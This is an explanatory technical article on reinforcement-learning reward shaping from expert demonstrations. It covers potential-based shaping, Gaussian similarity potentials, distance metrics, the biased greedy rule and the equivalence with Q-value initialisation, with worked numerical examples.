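# Reward shaping from expert demonstrations using state similarity

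## Background on rewards, demonstrations and potential functions

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numerical rewards as feedback. Reward shaping from expert demonstrations gives the agent an extra reward during training, computed from recordings of an expert doing the same task, to steer it towards what the expert did in similar situations. The original reward still defines success. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) introduced the version based on state similarity in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*. Their method relies on a general result about which extra rewards can be added without changing which behaviour is optimal, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

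### Rewards, policies and Q-values

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for every transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The task reward R defines the task, and people judge the agent by it.

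A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following one produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of their discounted sum, the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy that achieves the maximum from every state is optimal, and a task can have several optimal policies. Many tasks are divided into episodes that end when the agent enters a terminal state, such as the exit of a maze.

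The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of an optimal policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates them from experience. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it updates one entry in a table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

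The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that combines the reward just received with the best estimate at the next state. The estimates converge to the optimal Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. To keep exploring, agents commonly take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action otherwise.

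Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with three non-terminal states in a column and a terminal state at each end. The agent can move up or down. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom terminal state and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-value of moving down is 1 in the lowest non-terminal state, 0.9 in the middle one and 0.81 in the top one. Q-learning starts with a table of zeros. In Murphy's run, which in effect uses a learning rate of 1, the learned values spread back from the reward by one state per episode. The first episode to reach the bottom sets the entry for moving down from the lowest non-terminal state to 1, the next sets the middle entry to 0.9, and the one after that sets the top entry to 0.81.

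This is harmless with three states but becomes a serious problem when the task is long and the reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost every transition. Until the agent first reaches the goal, all its estimates are equal and it can only act at random. A random walker that starts in the top state of Murphy's column has a one in four chance of reaching the bottom before dropping out at the top. In a column of 99 states, the chance is one in a hundred, and the first success would still inform the agent about only one state.

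### How an extra reward can change the task

Reward shaping tries to provide this missing feedback. The designer adds a shaping reward F, trains the agent on R + F, and still evaluates it on R alone. However, the behaviour that maximises R + F may score badly on R.

The standard example is a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

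*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with a row of four states leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for every step to the right, a step right gives 2 in total and a step back left gives −1, so the round trip gives 1. The agent can repeat the round trip forever and collect more reward than it would by going to the goal, which gives its reward only once.

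### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the shaping reward be the discounted change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 to the reward for each step right, but now subtract 3 for each step left. The round trip therefore has a total reward of −2, the same as without any bonus.

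The general argument is a short piece of algebra. Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted shaping rewards along it:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every other term in between. The sum telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

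In a task that never ends, the first of these terms goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In an episodic task, setting the potential to zero at terminal states removes the term. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent doesn't choose that state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to physics, where the energy needed to cross a conservative force field depends on the end points and not on the path.

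Applied from any state, the same reasoning gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the Q-value under the shaped reward. The same number comes off every action in a state, so the best action is still the best. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy and not just the optimal ones, which means that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal, by the same margin. Loops deserve some care here. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out, single steps around a loop can still carry positive shaping rewards. What the agent cannot do is raise its total by going round.

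The identity also suggests setting Φ(s) to the best return available from s, which makes the optimal shaped value zero everywhere. In Murphy's column, the potentials are then 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom, with zero at both ends. Every step down gives a combined reward of exactly 0, while a step up gives an immediate loss of 0.81 from the top state, about 0.17 from the middle and 0.19 from the lowest. The agent can therefore detect a mistake after one wrong step, without waiting for the goal reward to propagate back to earlier states.

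Designers don't have such a potential in advance, since finding it amounts to solving the task, so they use rough substitutes. For a grid in which each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In Mountain Car, a test problem in which a car must get to the top of a hill, the car's height can serve as the substitute.

### What the 1999 theorem covers

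Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the potential-based form is both sufficient and necessary for policy invariance. Sufficiency, derived above, means that if F has this form, the shaped and original tasks have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities and task reward. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the necessity condition: if no potential produces F, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original.

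The necessity clause concerns the worst case over all environments, so a bonus of another form may not change the best plan in a particular task. For example, if the bonus in Klassen's row is cut from 3 to 1, still with no penalty for going left, no potential produces that bonus. Yet a round trip now loses 1, and heading straight for the goal remains the best plan. Ng and colleagues noted that further assumptions about the environment can make other rewards safe.

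The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might lead directly to any other. Jenner and colleagues let the designer rule out some transitions, as in a grid where the agent can only move to neighbouring squares but the position of the walls is unknown. Even then, rewards derived from bounded potentials are the only additive rewards that are safe in every environment consistent with that knowledge, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions can lead to them. For a single, fully specified task, the set of safe rewards is larger, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise all of it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

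Neither clause concerns learning speed. A potential that rises in the wrong direction leaves the optimal policies unchanged but may make them much slower to find. Bahrpeyma's survey treats whether shaping is safe and whether it helps as separate questions, and finds that there is far more theory on the first. A potential's usefulness comes entirely from the knowledge used to design it.

### Learning from demonstrations

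It is not always practical to write that knowledge as a formula. Height works for a car on a hill, but many tasks are easier to perform than to describe. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them, so it does not require a formula.

Learning from demonstration usually involves no task reward. The agent learns a policy that reproduces the recorded actions and generalizes to states outside the recordings. Brys and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this approach. First, recordings usually visit only part of the state space, so the policy has to extrapolate elsewhere and may be badly wrong. For example, an expert who always started in the middle of Murphy's column and walked down would provide no data about the top state. Second, human demonstrators make mistakes, and they may differ physically from the agent, so that a movement that suits a human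 arm suits a robot's arm less well. Without a reward, the agent cannot detect either problem, because it can judge its behavior only by how closely it matches the expert's.

An obvious response is to use the recordings as a starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Learning From Demonstration*, an early study of this idea, Schaal considered using demonstrations to prime the Q-function, the table or function that holds the Q-values. In 2002 work discussed by Brys and colleagues, Smart and Kaelbling first let the demonstrator control the system while the agent learned passively, then gave the agent control.

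### A task reward and demonstrations together

Brys and colleagues work in the same combined setting, where the agent has both a task reward and some demonstrations. They concede that an informative reward is hard to write for a complex task. A very sparse one, they argue, is often easy: it can be zero except when the agent reaches the goal or can no longer complete the task. Such a reward is a sound definition of success and a slow teacher. The demonstrations make up for the slowness, and they enter as a potential, which is high for an action that the expert took in a similar state and fades along a Gaussian curve as the states grow less alike. (This potential scores actions as well as states, which calls for extra care in how the agent chooses its actions.)

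Shaping with demonstrations reduces both weaknesses of imitation. In states unlike any in the recordings, the potential is flat and the agent learns from the task reward alone. Where the expert made a mistake, the potential at first steers the agent towards the same mistake, but the task reward can correct it. Brys and colleagues therefore don't need to assume that the expert is optimal. This protection applies to the policy the agent eventually learns, given enough exploration, but a poor demonstration can still slow training considerably.

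Demonstrations used to define a potential function cannot replace the task reward. If R is zero everywhere and the only reward comes from a potential over states, the shaping terms telescope and every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀). The agent might follow the expert for a while early in training, but the reward would not favour the expert's policy over any other. Unlike pure imitation, the method therefore needs an automatic way to recognise success or failure.

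Potential-based shaping also does not correct errors in the task reward. Suppose Randløv and Alstrøm's reward for progress had been the task reward itself, so that riding in circles was optimal. Adding a potential built from flawless recordings of an expert riding to the goal would leave circling optimal, because policy invariance preserves the behaviour that the task reward favours. The recordings might guide the agent towards the goal early on, but with enough training it would return to circling. An agent that simply copied the same recordings might have reached the goal.

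## Building a potential function from demonstrated actions

In their tutorial slides, *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, Brys and Taylor describe how to build the 2015 potential: "Place a Gaussian everywhere a state-action pair has been demonstrated". Each Gaussian is a bell-shaped bump centred on the demonstrated state.

### From recordings to scores

The designer builds the potential function from a list of demonstrated state-action pairs (s_d, a_d). The potential does not depend on the expert's rewards or the order of the pairs, so the designer can pool several demonstrations into one list. Each state is a vector of numbers. In Cart Pole, a test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, the vector holds the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

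These numbers come in different units, so the next step is to rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. The same bounds must apply to the recordings and the agent's states. Taylor, Kulis and Sha (2011) point out in *Metric Learning for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that when bounds are estimated from data, one noisy high reading and one noisy low reading can distort the scale.

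The method then compares the agent's state-action pair with each demonstrated pair. If the actions differ, the similarity is zero. If they match, it is

g(s, s_d) = exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d))

The covariance matrix Σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and in general it can treat each variable differently. Brys and colleagues always used Σ = σI, a single number σ times the identity matrix, which gives every variable the same weight. The formula then reduces to

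g(s, s_d) = exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ)

where ‖s − s_d‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors. The similarity is 1 when the states coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. A Gaussian probability density would also have a factor in front to make it integrate to 1. Brys and colleagues leave that factor out, so the peak has height 1 whatever the width. With it, cutting σ from 0.2 to 0.01 in two dimensions would raise the peak from about 0.8 to about 16, and changing the width would also change the strength of the guidance.

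The potential of a state-action pair is its highest similarity to any demonstrated pair with the same action:

Φ(s, a) = max g(s, s_d), over all demonstrated pairs (s_d, a)

If the expert never took action a, the potential for a is 0 in every state. Each action has its own potential landscape, which Brys and colleagues describe as mountain ranges along the recorded trajectories with flat plains elsewhere.

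Some later work leaves the action out of the potential. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025), a paper on searching for formulas that predict investment returns, restates the potential as the highest similarity between the agent's state and any demonstrated state. This version encourages the agent to move towards states the expert visited, but it gives every action in a state the same score, so it cannot favour the expert's action before the agent has seen where the actions lead.

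### A worked example with two variables

Suppose a state consists of two scaled coordinates. The expert went right at (0.2, 0.5) and up at (0.6, 0.5), and the agent is now at (0.3, 0.5). The nearest demonstration of "right" is 0.1 away, and the nearest demonstration of "up" is 0.3 away. With σ = 0.2, the potentials are

Φ(right) = exp(−0.1² / 0.4) = exp(−0.025) = 0.975

Φ(up) = exp(−0.3² / 0.4) = exp(−0.225) = 0.799

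"Down" and "left" get 0, because the expert never took either action.

In the 2015 method, Σ is a covariance matrix with σ on its diagonal, so σ is the variance. Most textbooks instead use σ for the standard deviation and write the variance as σ². *Geodesic Gaussian kernels for value function approximation* (Sugiyama, Hachiya and colleagues, 2008), for example, divides the squared distance by 2σ². In the 2015 method, a σ of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, which is nearly half the range of each variable. A programmer who takes 0.2 as the standard deviation gets a variance of 0.04 and a much narrower potential.

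| Action at (0.3, 0.5) | Distance to nearest demonstration | Variance 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.2 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.882 | 0.607 |
| Up | 0.3 | 0.799 | 0.325 | 0.011 |
| Down or left | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a variance of 0.2, the two demonstrated actions have similar scores, and the largest gap separates both of them from the actions the expert never took. A potential this wide mostly records which actions occur in the demonstrations at all. At a variance of 0.01, the potential distinguishes clearly between "right" and "up", but it also fades quickly and leaves more of the state space without guidance. (How to choose σ is a matter for a later section.)

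The order of the actions is the same in every column because a Gaussian always falls with distance and all actions share the same σ. The action with the nearest demonstration therefore gets the highest potential for any σ. Changing σ changes the potentials and the gaps between them, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

### Yes-or-no variables

In many tasks, some of the state variables are yes-or-no, coded as 1 or 0. In their tests on a version of the video game Super Mario Bros., Brys and colleagues used four of these: whether Mario can jump, whether he is on the ground, which way he faces and whether he can shoot fireballs. Two more variables give the horizontal and vertical position of the closest enemy within a 21 × 21 grid.

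A mismatch in one yes-or-no variable adds 1 to the squared distance. At σ = 0.5, the value used in those tests, the similarity is then exp(−1) = 0.37. Two mismatches give exp(−2) = 0.14, and each further one multiplies the similarity by 0.37 again. (Reading 0.5 as a standard deviation would give 0.14 for one mismatch and 0.02 for two.)

The enemy's position has much less influence. If the 21 columns are spread evenly from 0 to 1, moving the enemy by one column changes the scaled variable by 0.05 and leaves the similarity at 0.998. Moving it by ten columns lowers the similarity only to 0.78. By this measure, losing the ability to shoot fireballs changes the situation far more than an enemy moving from ten columns away to right beside Mario. This weighting is a side effect of giving every variable the same range, which a yes-or-no variable crosses in a single step.

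More detailed state descriptions increase this effect. *Introspective Q-learning and learning from demonstration* (Li, Brys and Kudenko, 2019) describes the Mario state with 27 variables, 23 of them yes-or-no. Eight of these record whether an enemy occupies each of the eight cells around Mario. When an enemy moves from one of these cells to another, one variable switches off and another switches on. Li and colleagues kept σ = 0.5 for this larger state, and at that value this small movement alone cuts the similarity to about 0.14. If three enemies do the same, it falls to about 0.002, although a player might well respond to both scenes the same way.

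### When straight-line distance misleads

The method assumes that an action that suited one state also suits states with similar numerical values. Walls are the simplest counterexample. Suppose a wall runs across a square room at height 0.5, from the left edge to horizontal position 0.8, leaving a gap on the right. The expert starts below the wall on the left, moves right at height 0.40, goes up through the gap, and moves back left at height 0.55 to a goal above the starting point.

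When the agent is just below the wall, at (0.3, 0.49), it should go right. The nearest demonstration of "right" is 0.09 away, on the lower path, but a demonstration of "left" is only 0.06 away, on the other side of the wall. With σ = 0.2, the potential is 0.991 for "left" and 0.980 for "right". Narrowing it to σ = 0.01 favors "left" more strongly, with 0.835 against 0.667 for "right". Until the task reward outweighs the potential, the agent is steered away from the gap.

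Demonstrations handle obstacles better than a potential based on distance to the goal, which can drive the agent into a wall. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that an agent sometimes has to move away from the goal to get around an obstacle, so it adds a simplified form of the Brys shaping term to a distance-based one. The expert's recorded actions already include the detour, but when the agent is off the expert's path, the nearest recorded state may be on the wrong side of an obstacle.

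One remedy is to measure distance along routes the agent can travel. Sugiyama and colleagues build a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are observed transitions. They find the shortest paths with Dijkstra's algorithm and use the path length in the Gaussian instead of the straight-line distance. In the room above, the shortest route from the agent to any demonstration of "left" goes around the end of the wall and is about 0.55 long. At σ = 0.2, the potential of "left" drops to about 0.47, well below the 0.980 for "right".

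Sugiyama and colleagues used these Gaussians to approximate value functions, not as potentials, but ordinary Gaussians extend through walls in either use. In one test, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach for an object past obstacles, with the two joint angles as the state. With ordinary Gaussians, the arm tried to move through an obstacle and got stuck, and the success rate never rose above 60%, however many Gaussians they added. Path-based Gaussians gave almost perfect policies. In another test, on a small wheeled robot with eight distance sensors, states with similar sensor readings could be many movements apart. With ordinary Gaussians, the robot backed away from a wall, then drove forward and ended up facing it again.

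Building the graph requires prior experience. For the arm, Sugiyama and colleagues first collected 50 series of 1,000 random movements. Collecting that much data may be impractical for an agent that uses demonstrations to reduce exploration, unless a simulator or a map can easily supply the transitions. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead trains a function to estimate the minimum number of actions between two states and uses the estimated distance to a goal as a potential.

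Straight-line distance can also overstate how different two states are. Scaling an angle from 0 to 1 puts 1° and 359° at opposite ends, where a potential with σ = 0.2 treats them as almost unrelated. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine fixes this case. More generally, *Metrics and Continuity in Reinforcement Learning* discusses behavioural metrics, which compare states by what happens after each action rather than by their coordinates. Two identical rooms at opposite ends of a building would then count as the same situation. Computing such a metric requires knowing the task's dynamics and, in many versions, its rewards.

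No distance measure can make up for important information missing from the state vector. The six Mario variables used by Brys and colleagues describe Mario and the nearest enemy but not the terrain. If the expert jumped over a pipe, "jump" gets the full potential of 1 whenever those six variables have the same values, even if there is no pipe.

### Learning how much each variable counts

Brys and colleagues note that the designer has to tailor Σ to each domain and suggest learning it from data, citing Taylor and colleagues, who learn a matrix W for the squared distance (s − s_d)ᵀW(s − s_d). W takes the place of Σ⁻¹ in the Gaussian. A variable with a small diagonal entry in W has little influence, and off-diagonal entries let the distance depend on combinations of variables.

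The algorithm, HOLLER, first lets the agent act at random for a few episodes. It then takes three movements that resulted from the same action at nearby times, checks which two are more alike in direction and size under the current W, and adjusts W to bring that pair closer together than the other. A penalty on large changes to W limits how much any single comparison can alter what the algorithm has learned. The procedure uses no demonstrations or rewards.

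Taylor and colleagues tested the learned distance in Mountain Car, using a learner that predicts the effects of actions by averaging data from nearby states. They first shrank the velocity variable to a hundredth of its proper range, as a careless designer might. By the end of training, the learner needed an average of 268 steps to finish an episode with ordinary distance and 199 with a distance learned from five random episodes. They also added a third variable containing only random numbers. The learner then averaged 164 steps with ordinary distance and 117 with the learned distance, which was about as good as without the useless variable.

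These results come from ten trials each and concern a different use of similarity, so they are indirect evidence for shaping. Still, they address the problems that poorly chosen units and irrelevant variables cause under equal scaling. They do not solve the wall problem, because a single matrix W applies everywhere in the state space and so cannot shorten distances on one side of a wall while lengthening distances across it.

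### Maximum, sum or average

Because the Gaussian decreases with distance, taking the maximum selects only the nearest demonstration of each action. A designer could combine the similarities in other ways, and the worked example shows what would change.

Summing the similarities instead of taking their maximum gives repeated demonstrations extra weight. If the expert had gone up twice at (0.6, 0.5), the sum for "up" at σ = 0.2 would be 1.597, well above 0.975 for "right", although "right" has the closer demonstration. An expert who lingered in one place would create a large peak there by producing many records. With the maximum, exact copies have no effect and the potential never exceeds 1.

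An average has the opposite fault, because distant demonstrations dilute close ones. If the expert also went right at (0.9, 0.5), that pair has a similarity of 0.407 to the agent's state. Adding this correct demonstration lowers the average for "right" to 0.691, below the 0.799 for "up", which reverses the ranking.

A third option is a weighted vote, which divides the total similarity for one action by the total for all actions. In the original example, "right" would get 0.55 and "up" 0.45. This accounts for how often the expert chose each action, but the shares add up to 1 even in states far from every recording. The potential would therefore lose its flat regions, and it would steer the agent strongly where the expert provided no data.

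Taking the maximum handles conflicting demonstrations poorly. Suppose the expert went right 99 times in a certain state and left once by mistake. Both actions have a demonstration at distance zero, so both get a potential of 1, and the potential no longer favors the correct action. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) notes that adding demonstrations makes noisy and contradictory pairs more likely, and that using them directly can then give the agent conflicting rewards. Brys and colleagues contrast this local use of each sample with a global summary such as a decision tree, which can smooth out stray actions but needs more data to work well. An earlier comparison by the same group, *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), also describes the Gaussian potential as capturing local information, and finds that a reward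 function inferred from the demonstrations can be more resilient to bad ones.

Li and colleagues keep the maximum but weight each stored pair by how well things went afterwards:

Φ(s, a) = ρ max [ g(s, s_d) · q̂(s_d, a) ]

Here q̂ is the discounted reward collected from that pair to the end of its episode, and ρ is a scaling factor. If going left by mistake led to a return of 0.2 and going right led to 0.9, the potentials in that state are 0.2ρ and 0.9ρ, so the potential function again favors going right. Computing the weights requires recorded rewards, which the 2015 method does not need. In a task that charges −1 per step, every q̂ may be negative, and the largest product then tends to come from the least similar pair because that product is closest to zero. Adding a constant that makes all the weights positive avoids this.

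### Computing cost

A literal implementation compares the agent's state with every recorded state. The longest demonstrations in the Cart Pole tests had 4,096 steps, so a training run of a million steps would need about four billion comparisons. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own version takes more time per learning step, but argue that needing fewer steps usually matters more. Their argument is most plausible when experience is hard to collect, as on a physical robot.

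To reduce computation, the program can compare squared distances and evaluate a single exponential at the end, since only the nearest demonstration of each action counts. Brys and colleagues also suggest storing the demonstrations in a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits the points in two along one variable at a time. To find the nearest point, the search goes down to the region containing the query and then skips any region farther away than the best match so far. With a separate tree for each action, a search in a few dimensions typically inspects only a small fraction of the points, but in high dimensions it can skip very little. As a common rule of thumb, a k-d tree needs many more than 2ᵈ points in d dimensions to be efficient, which for the 27 Mario variables means well over 134 million.

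They also suggest discarding samples that are too similar to ones already stored. The maximum rule limits the resulting loss. The Gaussian's steepest slope is 0.607/√σ, or about 1.36 at σ = 0.2, so dropping a sample within 0.01 of a stored sample with the same action lowers the potential by at most 0.014 anywhere. At σ = 0.01 the bound is 0.061, so less pruning is safe when the potentials are narrow. Two nearby samples with different actions must both be kept, because each action has its own potential landscape.

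For small discrete tasks, storing the potentials in a table is simpler still. The six-variable Mario state has about 7,000 possible values and there are 12 actions, so a program can compute all of the potentials, about 85,000, before training and look them up as the agent learns.

### Continuous actions

Giving different actions zero similarity only makes sense for a short list of distinct actions, and even then it can be crude. Each of the 12 Mario actions combines a direction with jumping or not and running or not. Under this rule, a demonstration of running right while jumping adds nothing to the potential of walking right while jumping.

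With continuous actions the rule breaks down. If the expert applied a motor torque of 0.50, an agent that applies 0.52 in the same state gets no credit, and since the agent will almost never reproduce a torque exactly, the potential is zero practically everywhere. Dividing the torque into intervals restores the original method, but it introduces arbitrary boundaries and the number of combinations multiplies with every extra motor. The natural alternative is a second Gaussian for the difference between actions:

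g = exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ) · exp(−‖a − a_d‖² / 2σ_a)

With σ_a = 0.01, the torque of 0.52 now gets 0.98. The designer has to choose this second width and scale the actions sensibly, as with states. The agent can no longer go through a list of actions to find the one with the highest score, so it has to solve an optimisation problem. The nearest-neighbour search has to cover states and actions together, and demonstrations are sparser in this higher-dimensional space. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) addresses the problem for robotics, where states and actions are continuous and high-dimensional, by replacing the stored samples with a trained generative model.

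## Using the potential without changing the best policy

Adding the potential to the task reward at every step would change the task, although it would be the simplest way to use the potential.

### Why similarity cannot be the reward

Suppose γ is 0.9, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. If the agent also received its similarity to the demonstrations as reward, staying on demonstrated pairs forever would be worth

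1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The goal is worth at most 1. If the expert paused somewhere along the way, the agent could stay there forever and collect 10 in total. Following the expert's route to a goal ten steps away would bring only about 6.9, with 6.5 from similarity and 0.4 from the goal.

A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem. In this example, pausing forever stops being attractive once the bonus falls below one ninth of the similarity. But even at one tenth, the agent would prefer the expert's ten-step route, worth 1.04, to a five-step shortcut the expert never demonstrated, worth 0.66, so it would copy the expert's detour rather than improve on it.

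*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives a general proof that adding a reward at each step can change which action is best if that reward depends on the action and isn't a difference of potentials. The added rewards don't cancel along a trajectory, so their sum depends on the whole sequence of actions.

### The action-dependent shaping reward

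Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potential-based shaping to potentials that score actions as well as states. The shaping reward becomes

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action, in state s′. This form is known as look-ahead advice, because the program can compute it only once it knows the next action.

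For a potential of 1 on demonstrated pairs and 0 elsewhere, the values at γ = 0.9 are:

| Step | Φ(s, a) | Φ(s′, a′) | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a demonstrated path | 0 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Staying on it | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Leaving it | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Staying off it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying on the path forever now brings −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −1 instead of +10. If the agent starts outside the path, joins it and never leaves, it gets 0.9 and then penalties whose discounted sum is −0.9. The total is 0, the same as if it had never joined.

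### Shifted Q-values and the biased greedy rule

For any trajectory that starts with the pair (s, a), the shaping rewards telescope as before and leave only −Φ(s, a), again provided that the potential is zero at terminal states. The Q-value under the shaped reward is therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

Unlike with a potential over states, each action now loses its own potential, and the actions most like the expert's lose the most. To recover the true ranking, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses:

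π(s) = the action a with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

The biased greedy rule selects an action that maximizes Q′ + Φ. This sum equals the true Q-value, so the action is best for the original task.

An agent that ignores the rule can end up doing the opposite of what the designer intended. Suppose the expert's action is worth 1.0 under the task reward and an undemonstrated alternative is worth 0.9:

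| Action | True value Q | Potential Φ | Learned value Q′ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alternative | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent that simply picks the action with the highest learned value takes the alternative. More training doesn't help, because 0 and 0.9 are the correct values under the shaped reward.

This happens because the shaping reward adds the demonstrated action's potential one step early, as the term γΦ(s′, a′) in the reward for the previous action. When the agent then takes the demonstrated action, the shaping reward subtracts Φ(s, a). By the time the agent chooses, it has already received the added term, so only the subtracted term differs between its options.

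A plain greedy agent therefore takes the expert's action only if its true advantage exceeds the difference in potentials. In the earlier two-coordinate example, at a variance of 0.2, "right" had a potential of 0.975 and "up" had 0.799. The agent would go right only if that were worth at least 0.176 more than going up, and at least 0.975 more than going down or left. When the goal reward is 1, few single steps make that much difference.

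Published descriptions of the guarantee can seem to conflict. Brys and colleagues write that the extended form preserves the total order over policies, while *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* states that the best policy of the shaped task generally differs from that of the original. The two are algebraically compatible because policies that start with the same action in the same state all lose the same amount and so keep their order, while comparing policies that start with different actions requires the correction. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) therefore make the biased rule a condition of policy invariance in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, and Bahrpeyma also holds that action-dependent advice is sound only if it modifies action selection.

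The agent also has to apply the correction when it explores. An agent that usually acts greedily and sometimes at random should use the biased rule for its greedy choices. An agent that uses a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability, should apply it to Q′ + Φ. Neither needs any change if the potential depends only on the state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains that these selection rules depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, which stay the same when one constant is added to all of them. An action-dependent potential changes those differences.

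Q-learning also needs the correction in its update, because the update uses the best next action, a′. This must be the action with the highest Q′ + Φ, and both the shaping reward and the value estimate must use it. If the program maximizes Q′ alone, it learns the values of a policy that avoids the expert's actions. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, doesn't need to select a separate a′ for the update because it uses the action the agent actually takes next.

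The agent also needs the potential after training. With a table of Q-values, the designer can add Φ to every entry once and then discard the demonstrations. With a neural network, the agent normally has to compute Φ each time it acts.

### Equivalence with initial Q-values

Another way to use the potential is to initialise the Q-table with it and add no shaping reward. One can prove by induction that this produces exactly the same behaviour as shaping with the biased rule.

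Take two agents with the same learning rate. The shaped agent starts with a table Q′ of zeros, receives the shaping reward and follows the biased rule. The initialised agent starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s, a), receives only the task reward and acts on Q directly. The claim is that if both process the same experience, then after every update

Q(s, a) = Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a) for every state-action pair

At the start this holds, because Φ = 0 + Φ. Now suppose it holds at some later point, and both agents process a step from s to s′ with action a and task reward r. Let a′ be the action with the highest Q′ + Φ in s′. By assumption, a′ also has the highest Q. The shaped agent's error, the quantity that its learning rate multiplies, is

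δ′ = r + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

Grouping each potential with its Q-value gives

δ′ = r + γ[Q′(s′, a′) + Φ(s′, a′)] − [Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a)] = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The last expression is the initialised agent's error, so both agents change the same entry by the same amount. The difference between their tables remains Φ, which completes the induction.

The proof assumes that both agents have the same experience, and the biased rule keeps this true. Both agents rank actions by the same numbers, so with the same random draws they choose the same actions and visit the same states. Under the plain rule, the shaped agent ranks actions by Q′, and the two histories soon diverge.

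A single update shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent takes a demonstrated action, receives no task reward and arrives in a state where the expert's next action also has a potential of 1. In the initialised table, the first action's entry moves from 1 towards 0.9 and becomes 0.95. In the shaped table, it moves from 0 towards −0.1 and becomes −0.05. An undemonstrated action still has 0 in both tables. With the biased rule, the agent compares 0.95 with 0 and keeps following the expert, but with the plain rule it compares −0.05 with 0 and abandons the expert's action in that state after one try.

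Wiewiora gives this induction for potentials over states and notes that it extends to Sarsa and to versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces. Eligibility traces spread each update over recently visited state-action pairs.

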